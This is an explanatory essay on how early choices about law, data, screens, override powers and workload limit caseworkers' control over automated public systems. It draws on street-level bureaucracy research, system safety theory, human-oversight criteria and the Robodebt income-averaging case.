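# How early design decisions limit frontline officials' control over automated public systems

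## Frontline officials and the decisions made before a system reaches them

Automated public systems are computer programs that score, rank or decide individual cases on behalf of a government body. Benefit offices use them to work out entitlements, tax authorities to pick returns for inspection, and police forces and child-protection teams to choose where to look first. In many of these systems, an official such as a caseworker, inspector or police officer still handles each case and formally has the final say. This official is the *frontline operator*. The program gives the operator an *output*, which can be anything from a risk score to a finished decision, and the operator can *override* it by replacing it with a different result. How much an operator can override depends on *upstream decisions*, the choices about law, purpose, data, software, powers and staffing that other people made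 before the case reached the operator.

In an invented example, Anna works in a city benefits office. A self-employed painter has applied for help with his rent, and her screen reads "refused: income above limit". She thinks this is wrong, because he has told her that his largest customer went bankrupt in March. But the screen doesn't show the income figure behind the refusal or the year it comes from. To find out, she would have to call another agency, and she has fourteen more files to close before five o'clock. Even if she had the figure, the form has only two buttons, "confirm" and "return for missing documents", and neither option would fit, since no documents are missing. She presses "confirm", and the painter receives a refusal letter with her name on it.

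Nobody did anything outrageous that afternoon, but years earlier someone had chosen the previous year's tax data as the measure of income, and someone else had left that figure off the screen.

### Why frontline work needs discretion, and why people fear it

Anna lacks *discretion*, the freedom in law and in practice to choose between different outcomes in an individual case. Freedom in practice matters as much as freedom in law. A statute may allow an exception for a sudden loss of income, but the exception doesn't help the painter if Anna has nowhere to enter it.

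The standard account of frontline discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with citizens face to face. He argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature can set the level of a benefit, for example, but a clerk decides whether a particular applicant gets it, and such decisions together make up the policy that citizens live under. A *street-level bureaucracy* is a public service in which frontline workers shape policy in this way.

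Lipsky traced frontline officials' discretion to the conditions of their work. One condition is that their goals are vague or conflicting. Welfare offices are supposed to support people's incomes and also reduce dependency. Congress never settled the conflict because neither side could win, so the offices were left to deal with it. Another is that there are always too many cases, so officials have to choose who gets attention. Legal-aid lawyers responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working on a dozen. In one court, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less.

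Rules also cannot cover every situation, such as every hostile encounter a police officer might face. Even where detailed rules exist, people often do not want officials to apply them blindly. They want a sentence to fit the offender's circumstances and a teacher to notice the particular child. Writing more rules does not reliably help. Welfare regulations were so extensive, and changed so often, that staff could apply them only selectively, which gave staff back the discretion the rules were meant to remove. Lipsky was writing in 1980, and his claim that some situations are too complicated to program is the part of his argument most vulnerable to better software. His claim about compassion is less vulnerable because it concerns what people want from a public service.

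Frontline officials can use their discretion to undermine a policy. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to protect their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files got lost, and the integration plan failed.

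Doctors at US veterans' hospitals also bent a rule, in their case to help patients. The rule forbade outpatient treatment except for people awaiting admission, and doctors apparently listed patients as awaiting admission whom they never expected to admit. After outpatient care became legal, the number of patients listed this way at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. The same freedom let Boston's housing staff discriminate, and it is hard to see how a general rule could prevent that discrimination without also stopping doctors from helping their patients.

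People still complain about favouritism and inconsistency. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, a study of Danish social work, describes pressure on discretion for its "apparent subjectivity and randomness". It also describes a government plan to standardise laws and remove discretion where possible, so that automated case management could spread. Software appeals to reformers partly because they hope it will do what Boston's rule could not.

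### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) follows two Dutch agencies over several decades and describes three types of organisation.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Keep records | Assess cases | Run the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
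| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Law | Open, ample discretion | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion for those who carry it out |

Student grants passed through all three. Originally, officials judged each student's talent and need, often knowing the student personally, and their judgment could be very poor. Girls might get less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. A department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

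The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print letters. Automation then expanded in small steps, each of which made the next easier. To print decisions from a template, the agency had to define categories of decision. These categories let it assess more cases by a standard method. It then knew exactly which information it needed and could collect it on a standard form. By the early 1980s, officials only accepted or rejected the computer's proposed decision, which in practice meant pressing a button to accept. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. A person now assessed an application only if the student formally objected. From the later 1990s, students increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

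The change was more abrupt for speeding fines. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the Netherlands simultaneously moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras now record the number plate and a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but Bovens and Zouridis write that after the change the law no longer permitted this and the organisation had no means of doing it.

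Their article's central claim is that discretion in such agencies moves to the designers, who decide what a vague term means, which definition of income applies and which databases to connect. They use the term *system-level bureaucracy* for an agency in which software settles individual cases and designers hold the discretion. In their example, the designers of the student grant system built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the software, and the administrative court rejected that reading. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every applicant whose case depends on that rule, while a clerk's misreading harms only the clerk's own clients. How a mistake gets repaired also differs. As Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, a frontline official could soften a rule for one person, but an encoded rule softens only when someone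 redesigns the system.

Bovens and Zouridis did not see all of this as a loss, since automation stops officials from judging applicants by details such as whether they came by car. But they worried that excessive rigidity is also arbitrary, because it ignores facts that ought to count. They proposed hardship clauses, citizen panels, public access to the decision rules and parliamentary scrutiny of the software. Their claim covers only what they call decision factories, large agencies that process thousands of cases under laws with an if/then structure. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. People can easily forget this limit when they cite the article in discussions of predictive policing or child protection.

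Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, updated the account with two more Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer made 77 percent of the decisions on applications for child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. Civil servants handled the rest, which the system had flagged as a possible fraud risk or which had an international element and too little data. For income tax, computers decided about 90 percent of 11 million returns a year, and officials handled the rest, which fraud-risk rules had selected.

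These cases go beyond the 2002 article in two ways. One is that the agencies relied on each other's data. A municipality registers a birth, which triggers a prepared application for child benefit. The decision on that benefit then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. An error can therefore start in an office the operator has never dealt with, and it can be hard to remove. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a coded decision after the agency had withdrawn it, and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because the software had been added to over many years.

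The other is that software now selects the cases that people see. A tax official may have real discretion, but only over the returns that the software selects. Data analysts, who look for patterns that suggest fraud or error, gain influence over this selection without handling any cases. Zouridis and colleagues add that formal authority has not moved, because a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application. They also cite earlier research suggesting that the transfer of discretion was incomplete. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that officials in system-level agencies had kept room for interpretation, and that computerisation had hidden this from managers. Officials who enter cases into a system can still choose how to describe them.

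### What Dutch inspectors reported

Frontline staff should notice if software takes away their discretion. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested this at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, whose inspectors visit slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. In 2018 the authority was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations, and the system generated a verdict on whether the business complied, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

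The two researchers surveyed the authority's inspectors that autumn and received 549 complete responses. They measured discretion as the inspectors perceived it, which can differ from the discretion the law grants and the discretion people use. They also measured three aspects of how inspectors enforce: legal style (how strictly they apply rules and stress sanctions), facilitation (how far they explain rules and weigh mitigating circumstances), and accommodation (how far they take account of other people's views, such as those of fellow inspectors). They expected that inspectors with INSPECT would feel less free, and that this would make them more legalistic and less flexible.

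The results only partly supported this. Inspectors who worked with INSPECT reported less discretion (a standardised coefficient of −0.086) and were somewhat more legalistic (0.097). But they were also more accommodating (0.109), the opposite of the prediction, and did not differ clearly in facilitation. De Boer and Raaphorst found no significant evidence that perceived discretion accounted for the differences in any of the three enforcement styles. They suggest that the system may steer inspectors directly, by giving them a fixed form to fill in and a verdict to start from.

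This evidence is weak. Only 82 of the 549 inspectors used INSPECT, and the results for perceived discretion and for accommodation are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A survey taken at a single moment cannot establish that the software caused the differences. Perceived discretion was measured by a single question about whether working with the "intervention policy" feels like a harness, and inspectors without INSPECT also had to follow that policy. The effect is also small, with a raw correlation equivalent to roughly 0.7 of a point on a ten-point scale. A few months after the survey, the minister cancelled the system over its cost and poor project management, so nobody could repeat the survey once inspectors had got used to the system.

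Still, the survey offers some support for the view that software reduces how free officials feel. It offers no evidence that this feeling explains how they then behave, so a manager will not learn how a system affects decisions by asking staff whether they feel free.

### Software that adds discretion

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named two positions on how technology affects frontline discretion. Under the curtailment thesis, technology reduces discretion or makes it disappear. Under the rival enablement thesis, it gives frontline workers extra resources to act with, such as time or knowledge. The enablement thesis seems plausible at first sight. If Anna's screen had displayed the income figure and its date, next to three earlier cases in which the office had accepted a sudden loss of work, she would have had more practical freedom than a clerk with a paper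 file.

*Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), a Harvard paper, calls Bovens and Zouridis's concern "understandable but imprecise", arguing that people can make better decisions with AI's help under constant evaluation. This is a fair point, but it partly concerns a different kind of system. Bovens and Zouridis had in mind agencies where no official handles routine cases, whereas the paper discusses police officers and child welfare workers who still make the decisions.

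Field studies suggest that officials do more than give way to a new tool or profit from it. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave frontline workers more information for assessing people, but that the workers used the tools only in part and favoured their traditional relationship with clients. Ranerup, in *Digital discretion*, cites a study of a Norwegian court in which technology had no undue influence on discretion, partly because the cases were socially complex. Alshallaqi, in a case study of one agency that went digital, concludes that the discretion of designers and that of frontline staff "shape rather than displace each other". Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, give a broader review of 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They judge, by contrast, that street-level bureaucracy is shrinking overall, and that the change can strengthen ethical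 and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

The enablement thesis seems right about what software can do, but it is little help in predicting what a given agency will get. Someone other than Anna decides whether her screen displays the income figure.

### Decision support and automated decisions

Much of this disagreement is easier to handle if we distinguish *decision support* from *automated decisions*. In decision support, software produces an output and an official decides the case. In an automated decision, the software settles the case, and an official looks at it only if something later prompts a review, typically an objection from the citizen. Dutch speeding fines are automated decisions. INSPECT was decision support, though inspectors had to go through a supervisor to override it.

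These terms apply more safely to cases than to whole systems. In Dutch child benefit, a computer decided most applicants' cases and a civil servant decided the others. A system's official description can also lag behind practice. In the early 1980s, Dutch officials were formally responsible for assessing every student grant, so an auditor who read only the rules would have classified the system as decision support.

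Software influences decisions even when it only supports the staff who make them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, found a large group of tools whose stated purpose is to help staff prioritise their work, and many others that flag anomalies. Analysts can still choose whether to open an investigation or dismiss a flag. But if the software doesn't flag a case, staff may never open the file, and so have no chance to override the software.

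Keeping an official in the process is not always the cautious option. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis cite research published in 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. This is an early instance of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level bureaucracy, in which an official still operates the system, may be the worst of their three types. One old study cannot settle that, and the answer presumably depends on what the official can see and do.

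### The order in which the choices come

A public body makes these choices over months or years, roughly in this order. Real projects skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the order is useful because a later choice rarely makes up for a bad earlier one. For example, a "change" button would not have helped Anna much while the income figure stayed hidden.

1. **Legal rule.** Legislators and policy staff write the conditions, and developers turn them into code. For the painter, the decisive step was the one that made "income" mean last year's income.
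2. **Data.** The agency picks its sources and codes, often from other agencies' records, and sets the criteria that send some cases to a person and leave the others to the software.
3. **Screen.** Designers settle what the operator sees: a bare result, or the result with the facts and reasons behind it.
4. **Powers.** Management decides whether an operator may change a result, and on what terms. INSPECT's requirement of a supervisor's permission belongs here, and so do Anna's two buttons.
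5. **Workload.** Staffing and targets fix how many minutes a case gets. An operator with full legal power to override and fourteen files to close by five will use the power sparingly.
6. **Hazard analysis.** Before launch, the agency can search the whole arrangement for *hazards*, states of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions. The methods come from *system safety*, the branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control over a system of people, rules and machines. A city might start from the loss it wants to prevent, for instance the wrongful denial of benefits, which is the example that *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives, and work back to how its own procedures could produce that loss.
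7. **Operation.** The system goes live, and the law, the population and the staff all keep changing around it. The agency can now count overrides and check whether they were right. It can also learn from people like Anna, provided that someone with authority over the first five choices reads what they report.

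## What an operator needs in order to control an automated system

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after a short maintenance stop. In hindsight the operators seem to have done almost everything wrong. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot, left alarms unanswered and never used the manual trip switches. An investigator could easily have attributed the explosion to human error alone.

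Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and pioneer of system safety, gives a fuller account in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The operators had not been trained to start up the plant, and the control software gave them almost no help with a restart. It didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and turned up the heat. They thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. Everyone, including the plant's designers, believed that the warming liquid could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The safety devices worked as designed, but one of them shut the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system and trapped the gas that burst the reactor.

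Anna, the caseworker who confirmed the painter's refusal, was in a similar position. Her software applied its rule correctly, but she couldn't see that it was using last year's income.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break until someone gets hurt. To prevent accidents, they made the parts stronger or put barriers between the links. This works well for valves and cables, which wear out, but software doesn't. According to Leveson, most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, so the program does exactly what its developers intended, but that behavior is unsafe where people use it.

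Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she first presented in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2016). STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A system has to stay within limits called safety constraints, such as the rule that train doors must not close on a passenger. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint, whether or not any part has failed. A benefits office might adopt the constraint that it must not refuse applicants because of income they no longer have.

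Enforcing a constraint requires a loop with five elements, all of which are present when a thermostat heats a room. The thermostat is the *controller* and the room is the *controlled process*. Switching the heating on or off is the *control action*, and the temperature reading is the *feedback*. The thermostat also needs a *process model*, which represents the state of the controlled process and how it will respond to control actions. Its model contains only the current temperature, the desired temperature and the rule that heating makes the room warmer.

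In the benefits office, Anna is a controller and the painter's claim is the controlled process. Her control actions are pressing the two buttons, and her feedback is what reaches her screen, desk or phone. Her process model is what she believes about his income and about what will happen when she presses a button. The software is also a controller, and its process model still has last year's earnings as the painter's current income. Anna therefore needs to understand both the painter's circumstances and how the software reaches its result.

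Many accidents happen because a process model doesn't match reality. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring in the belief that the car deck doors were shut. *Engineering a Safer World* lists four ways in which control can then go wrong, and each has an equivalent in a benefits office:

- The controller takes a harmful action, such as refusing the painter.
- The controller fails to take a necessary action, such as asking for this year's accounts.
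- The action comes too early or too late, for instance after his landlord has evicted him.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long, as when a payment ends before he has found new customers.

Feedback can also mislead. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had moved, but the indicator registered only that power had reached the valve. A "correction sent" message has the same weakness if it appears when Anna's correction leaves her office, whether or not the tax authority changes its record.

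Anna has other controllers above her. Leveson draws a hierarchy that runs from the legislature through regulators and managers down to the people and machines that run the process. Each level sets limits for the level below and depends on feedback from it. A parallel hierarchy covers development, and the two must exchange information. In Anna's case, one line runs from parliament through the ministry and the agency's managers to her desk. The other runs from the ministry through a project manager to the developers who built her screen. Every controller in both lines has a process model that can be wrong. For example, a minister might believe that caseworkers check every refusal when they don't, which is the same kind of mistake the ferry captain made.

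In her 2026 article, Leveson adds three management principles to the loop: responsibility, authority and accountability. Anna's office gave her responsibility and accountability, since her name is on the letter, but very little authority.

An omission at a higher level can leave an operator with no good way to check a decision. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios, and the helicopters' older sets couldn't pick up their broadcasts. The pilots had instructions to switch to an ordinary radio mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list of those types omitted the Black Hawk.

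### Why "human error" explains so little

Investigators attribute 70 to 80 percent of accidents to operator error. *Engineering a Safer World* explains this by noting that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures usually make sense given their workload and deadlines. After an accident, an investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, even though people had routinely broken the same rule without an accident. An investigator would also find broken rules among Lipsky's welfare workers, who could apply their constantly changing regulations only selectively.

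In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. The official report listed four causes, all of them things the crew had done or failed to do. One was that the crew had not gone back to basic radio navigation when the flight computer became confusing and required too much work. The computer had removed intermediate points of the route from the display, and it used different names from the pilots' charts, but the investigators classed these only as "contributory". A US jury later held the airline 75 percent responsible and divided the rest between two companies that had supplied parts of the computer system. Leveson regards this division as arbitrary, and it doesn't help anyone prevent another crash.

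She concludes that "operator behavior is a product of the environment in which it occurs", and that changing the environment works better than reward and punishment. This is good advice for managers, because if the agency dismissed Anna, her successor would have the same screen and two buttons. But it goes too far as a general claim, because officials in identical conditions behave differently. The Boston housing staff who steered favoured applicants around the integration rule did so deliberately.

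Leveson also does not think that frontline staff should simply decide for themselves. Some researchers point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, and take this as evidence that safe organisations trust frontline judgment. Leveson replies that the sailor can only abort, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At busy city airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A caseworker rarely has an option as safe as the sailor's. If Anna refuses the painter, he may lose his home, and if she pays him wrongly, he may end up in debt to the agency. Her decision can also trigger decisions at other agencies, as it would in Dutch child benefit. If she is given more power, she therefore also needs to know more about what happens outside her office.

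### Four conditions for control

Control theory sets four conditions that any controller, human or machine, has to meet. Each can be turned into a question about a caseworker.

| Condition | Question about a caseworker | Anna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Does she know which outcomes she must prevent, and what comes first when they conflict with her targets? | Unclear: she wants a correct decision, but has fourteen more files to close by five |
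| Action | Can she change the result, or start something that will change it, before the harm occurs? | No: neither button corrects the income |
| Observation | Can she find out what the applicant's circumstances are now? | Hardly: she would have to call another agency |
| Process model | Does she understand how the software reached its result, and what will happen if she changes it? | Partly: she suspects a mistake but can't locate it |

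A caseworker needs all four, because meeting three of them doesn't make up for missing the fourth.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy reached a similar list by asking when a person who supervises an AI system actually reduces its risks. They concluded that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

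*Causal power*, which is close to the action condition, is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. Anna's "return for missing documents" is a pseudo-option in the painter's case. The Dutch inspectors who needed a supervisor's permission to depart from INSPECT's verdict had a real but unattractive option.

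*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what each intervention would achieve. It covers both observation and the process model. An agency is better off treating these separately because they have different remedies. The agency can fix a missing income figure by adding a field to the screen, but an official who misunderstands the software needs training or a better explanation.

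*Fitting intentions* means the person wants to reduce the risks. This resembles the goal condition, but an agency can give a goal to someone who doesn't share it. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use every power of the role to make the results worse.

People have *self-control* if they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Control theory has no counterpart to this condition because devices such as thermostats don't get tired. Exhaustion undermines self-control, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, connects self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy at work, so it depends partly on managers.

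Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. It seems to follow that Anna isn't morally responsible for the refusal with her name on it, though Sterz and colleagues caution against using their account as a legal definition. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

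Sterz and colleagues base their list on conceptual argument, and they deliberately use vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. An agency can use the list to find out what its caseworkers lack, but it has to decide for itself how much knowledge or power is enough.

Supervision can also be split among several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Anna sees one painter's case, but an analyst with a year's refusals could notice that self-employed people kept losing help after a bad year and ask for a change to the income rule.

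### What happens to 500 wrong outputs

Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Suppose, for example, that a system produces 500 wrong outputs in a year and that correcting each one requires several such conditions to be met in turn.

| Hurdle | Share that clears it | Wrong outputs still in the running | Lost here |
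|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the error is visible | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| The official has time to look | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| The official recognises the error | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| The official may change the result | 80% | 72 | 18 |

Officials correct 72 of the 500 errors, about 14 percent, and 428 people are left with a wrong result.

Suppose better training raises recognition from 60 to 90 percent. Officials would then correct 150 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 108 errors, half as many again as before, but 392 would remain. Even perfect recognition would give only 120 corrections, because officials never get a proper look at the other 350 cases. If they had time to look at every case with visible evidence, they would correct 144 without extra training. Removing every limit on overrides, also without extra training, would bring the total only to 90. The hurdle with the lowest percentage, here time, has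 the most room for improvement.

Preventing errors reduces the number left uncorrected more than any of these measures. If developers halved the number of wrong outputs to 250, officials would correct only 36, but 214 errors would remain instead of 428.

The calculation applies each percentage only to cases that passed the previous step. It assumes that all errors count equally, that officials make every change they recognise as necessary and are allowed to make, and that nobody appeals. Its most doubtful assumption is that one percentage can change while the others stay the same. If the agency adds documents to the screen, evidence might be visible in 90 percent of the wrong cases, but the extra reading might leave officials time to look at only a third of those cases. That would leave 150 cases (500 × 0.9 × 1/3), and the final figure would again be 72.

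It also leaves out correct outputs that officials override by mistake. If the 500 errors are among 10,000 outputs and officials wrongly change 1 percent of the 9,500 correct ones, they create 95 new errors, more than the 72 they fix.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises a related calculation. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) Organisations often multiply the low failure probabilities of separate parts and ignore the risk because the result is tiny, even though the parts affect each other. The same problem makes the 72 unsuitable as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for asking an agency which of the four percentages it has ever measured.

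### Dobbe's case for system safety in AI

Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can make an AI system safe by working on the model alone. In his example of predictive policing, developers may remove measurable bias from a model that predicts crime, but officers still choose whom to arrest. If they make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already police heavily, those arrests can become training data for the next version of the model. Testing the model alone won't reveal this problem, so the analyst also has to examine where the data comes from and how officers use the predictions.

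Kroll and colleagues cite a similar failure in US health care. A model that allocated care to high-risk patients used past costs to measure how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly concerned about bias.

Dobbe also applies the four control conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He finds failings under each condition. In his view, the designers' model of what the system controlled should have included the effects of a false accusation on a family's money and health.

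He recommends three of Leveson's design principles, which would suit a benefits office with little adaptation. Operators should have more than one way to prevent harm, so Anna might accept a bank statement when the tax data are out of date. They should be able to act in steps, for instance by making a provisional payment before a final decision. They should also be able to notice a mistake while it is still reversible, which the office could allow for simply by holding each refusal letter for a day.

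Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, directed the same argument at the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written for a summit in Paris. He objected that its definition of a system covered models, interfaces and filters but left out the people who use them. He also thought its authors confused safety with reliability. In his view, high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Very accurate facial recognition can help a malicious user persecute a minority. Weather predictions can be wrong without making flying unsafe, because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. He also objected to leaving users responsible for malfunctions that developers can foresee but users can't.

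The painter's case supports Dobbe on the first half of that claim. The software was perfectly reliable, and its refusal would have passed a test against its specification. But reliability still matters a great deal, as the effect of halving the 500 errors shows. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is harder to accept. He gives good reasons to think nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but an agency might still be able to use such a model safely for one narrow task. He also notes that the experts' report identifies a need for system safety approaches, though not in its executive summary or recommendations, so part of the dispute is about emphasis.

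### From aircraft to welfare

One objection to this approach is that people disagree about what counts as a loss in welfare, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is one. Some people think the worst mistake is to refuse someone in need, and others think it is to pay someone who isn't entitled. The goals are political and may conflict, as when Congress left welfare offices to both support incomes and reduce dependency. Because "safe" has no agreed meaning in welfare, an engineer who draws up a list of losses is making policy.

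Practitioners have raised similar doubts. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They asked about two safety engineering methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on STAMP. The interviewees liked the methods' structure, but one warned that analysts would have to rely on insufficient proxies for social phenomena, and another said that a big challenge was who is in the room when a team assesses risks. Rismani and colleagues conclude that the methods can't settle whether a technology is good for society. An analysis of gender-classification software might make it slightly safer without addressing whether anyone should automate the task. These were first impressions from industry, and the study excluded people who work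 in government.

One reply is that system safety never depended on complete agreement about goals. *Engineering a Safer World* defines an accident as any unplanned and undesired loss, including a financial loss, and applies STAMP to the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. Aviation also has conflicting goals, since the best route for one aircraft may not be best for air traffic as a whole.

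A city can also start without a theory of justice, by listing wrongful refusals and wrongful payments as losses and stating how many of one it will accept to avoid the other. Officials already make this choice whenever they set a threshold, often without writing it down. The analysis can't determine which choice is right, but it lets other people see the choice and object to it.

Dobbe concedes much of the objection. He calls safety a deeply normative concept, says it would be naive to expect a straightforward transfer, and warns that these methods always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". He proposes giving vulnerable people a say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* moves toward this by combining STAMP's hierarchy with participatory mapping of public algorithms.

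These replies deal fairly well with the disagreement about goals, but they don't show that the method works in a benefits office. Even in engineering, according to Leveson, there have been very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, an established method in the process industry. The most useful one she cites concerns a fertiliser plant.

Feedback is a bigger problem, because an agency can easily miss a wrong refusal, unlike a plane crash. A painter who is wrongly refused may borrow money from his brother and never write to the office again, and in the agency's records his case will look like a correct refusal. Appeals reveal some of these errors. Dedyaev points out that an effective appeal procedure forces a system to bear some of the consequences of its errors. But an agency learns of errors this way only when people know they can appeal and have the energy to do it.

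## Turning legal rules into software, and keeping the two in step

Suppose the law on the painter's rent assistance contains this sentence: "The city may refuse assistance if the applicant's income is too high, unless there are special circumstances." A clerk with a paper file can apply the sentence as it stands, but a program has to look up a particular number, compare it with another and do something definite. So before anyone writes code, the project team has to settle several points that the legislature left open.

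The team starts with the word "income". It could mean what the applicant earned last month or expects to earn this year, but the team picks last year's taxable income because the tax authority can supply it electronically. It turns "too high" into a threshold of €24,000, so an applicant with €24,001 is over the limit. No database has a field for "special circumstances", so the team leaves the exception for a later version, which never gets a budget. The team also decides that applicants whose tax records are missing will be paid nothing until the records arrive. The finished rule refuses anyone whose taxable income last year was above €24,000.

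The team could defend each of these choices, and a court might accept some of them. But under the law the city "may" refuse people over the income limit, and the program refuses all of them. Nobody decided to make refusal mandatory. The team could have preserved the city's choice by having the program hand these cases to a person, with a rule such as "If last year's income is above €24,000, send the file to Anna". This would have taken up Anna's time, and saving staff time is usually one of the reasons for buying the software.

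### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's best-known welfare scandal also concerned what counts as income. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt sought to recover overpayments by comparing welfare recipients' tax records with the earnings they had reported. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. When the software had no more detailed data, it spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real earnings.

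In an invented example, Nina picks fruit for 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$2,000 in each and claiming nothing. For the other 13 she has no work and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Claimants in this example can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Nina reports everything correctly and owes nothing. But her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

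| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights with work |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$150 | None claimed |
| False overpayment | A$450 | None |

The benefit due on A$1,000 is 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when Nina had no work, and sends her a bill for A$5,850.

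Averaging produces a false debt for only some people. Someone who claims all year and alternates between earning A$400 and A$800 a fortnight should receive alternating payments of A$450 and A$250. Averaging their earnings to A$600 gives two payments of A$350, which add up to the same total. The method goes wrong when people work for part of the year and don't claim while they are working, or when their earnings sometimes rise so high that the benefit stops (above A$1,300 in this example). A developer who tested the software only on people with steady wages would not have found the error.

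An official with Nina's payslips would have quickly spotted the mistake. Before Robodebt, compliance officers treated a mismatch with the tax records as a reason to investigate, and they could get evidence from employers themselves. The scheme took most of this work away from them. Instead, the department wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past, so recipients had to disprove debts that the department had never established. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the documents, the software used the average.

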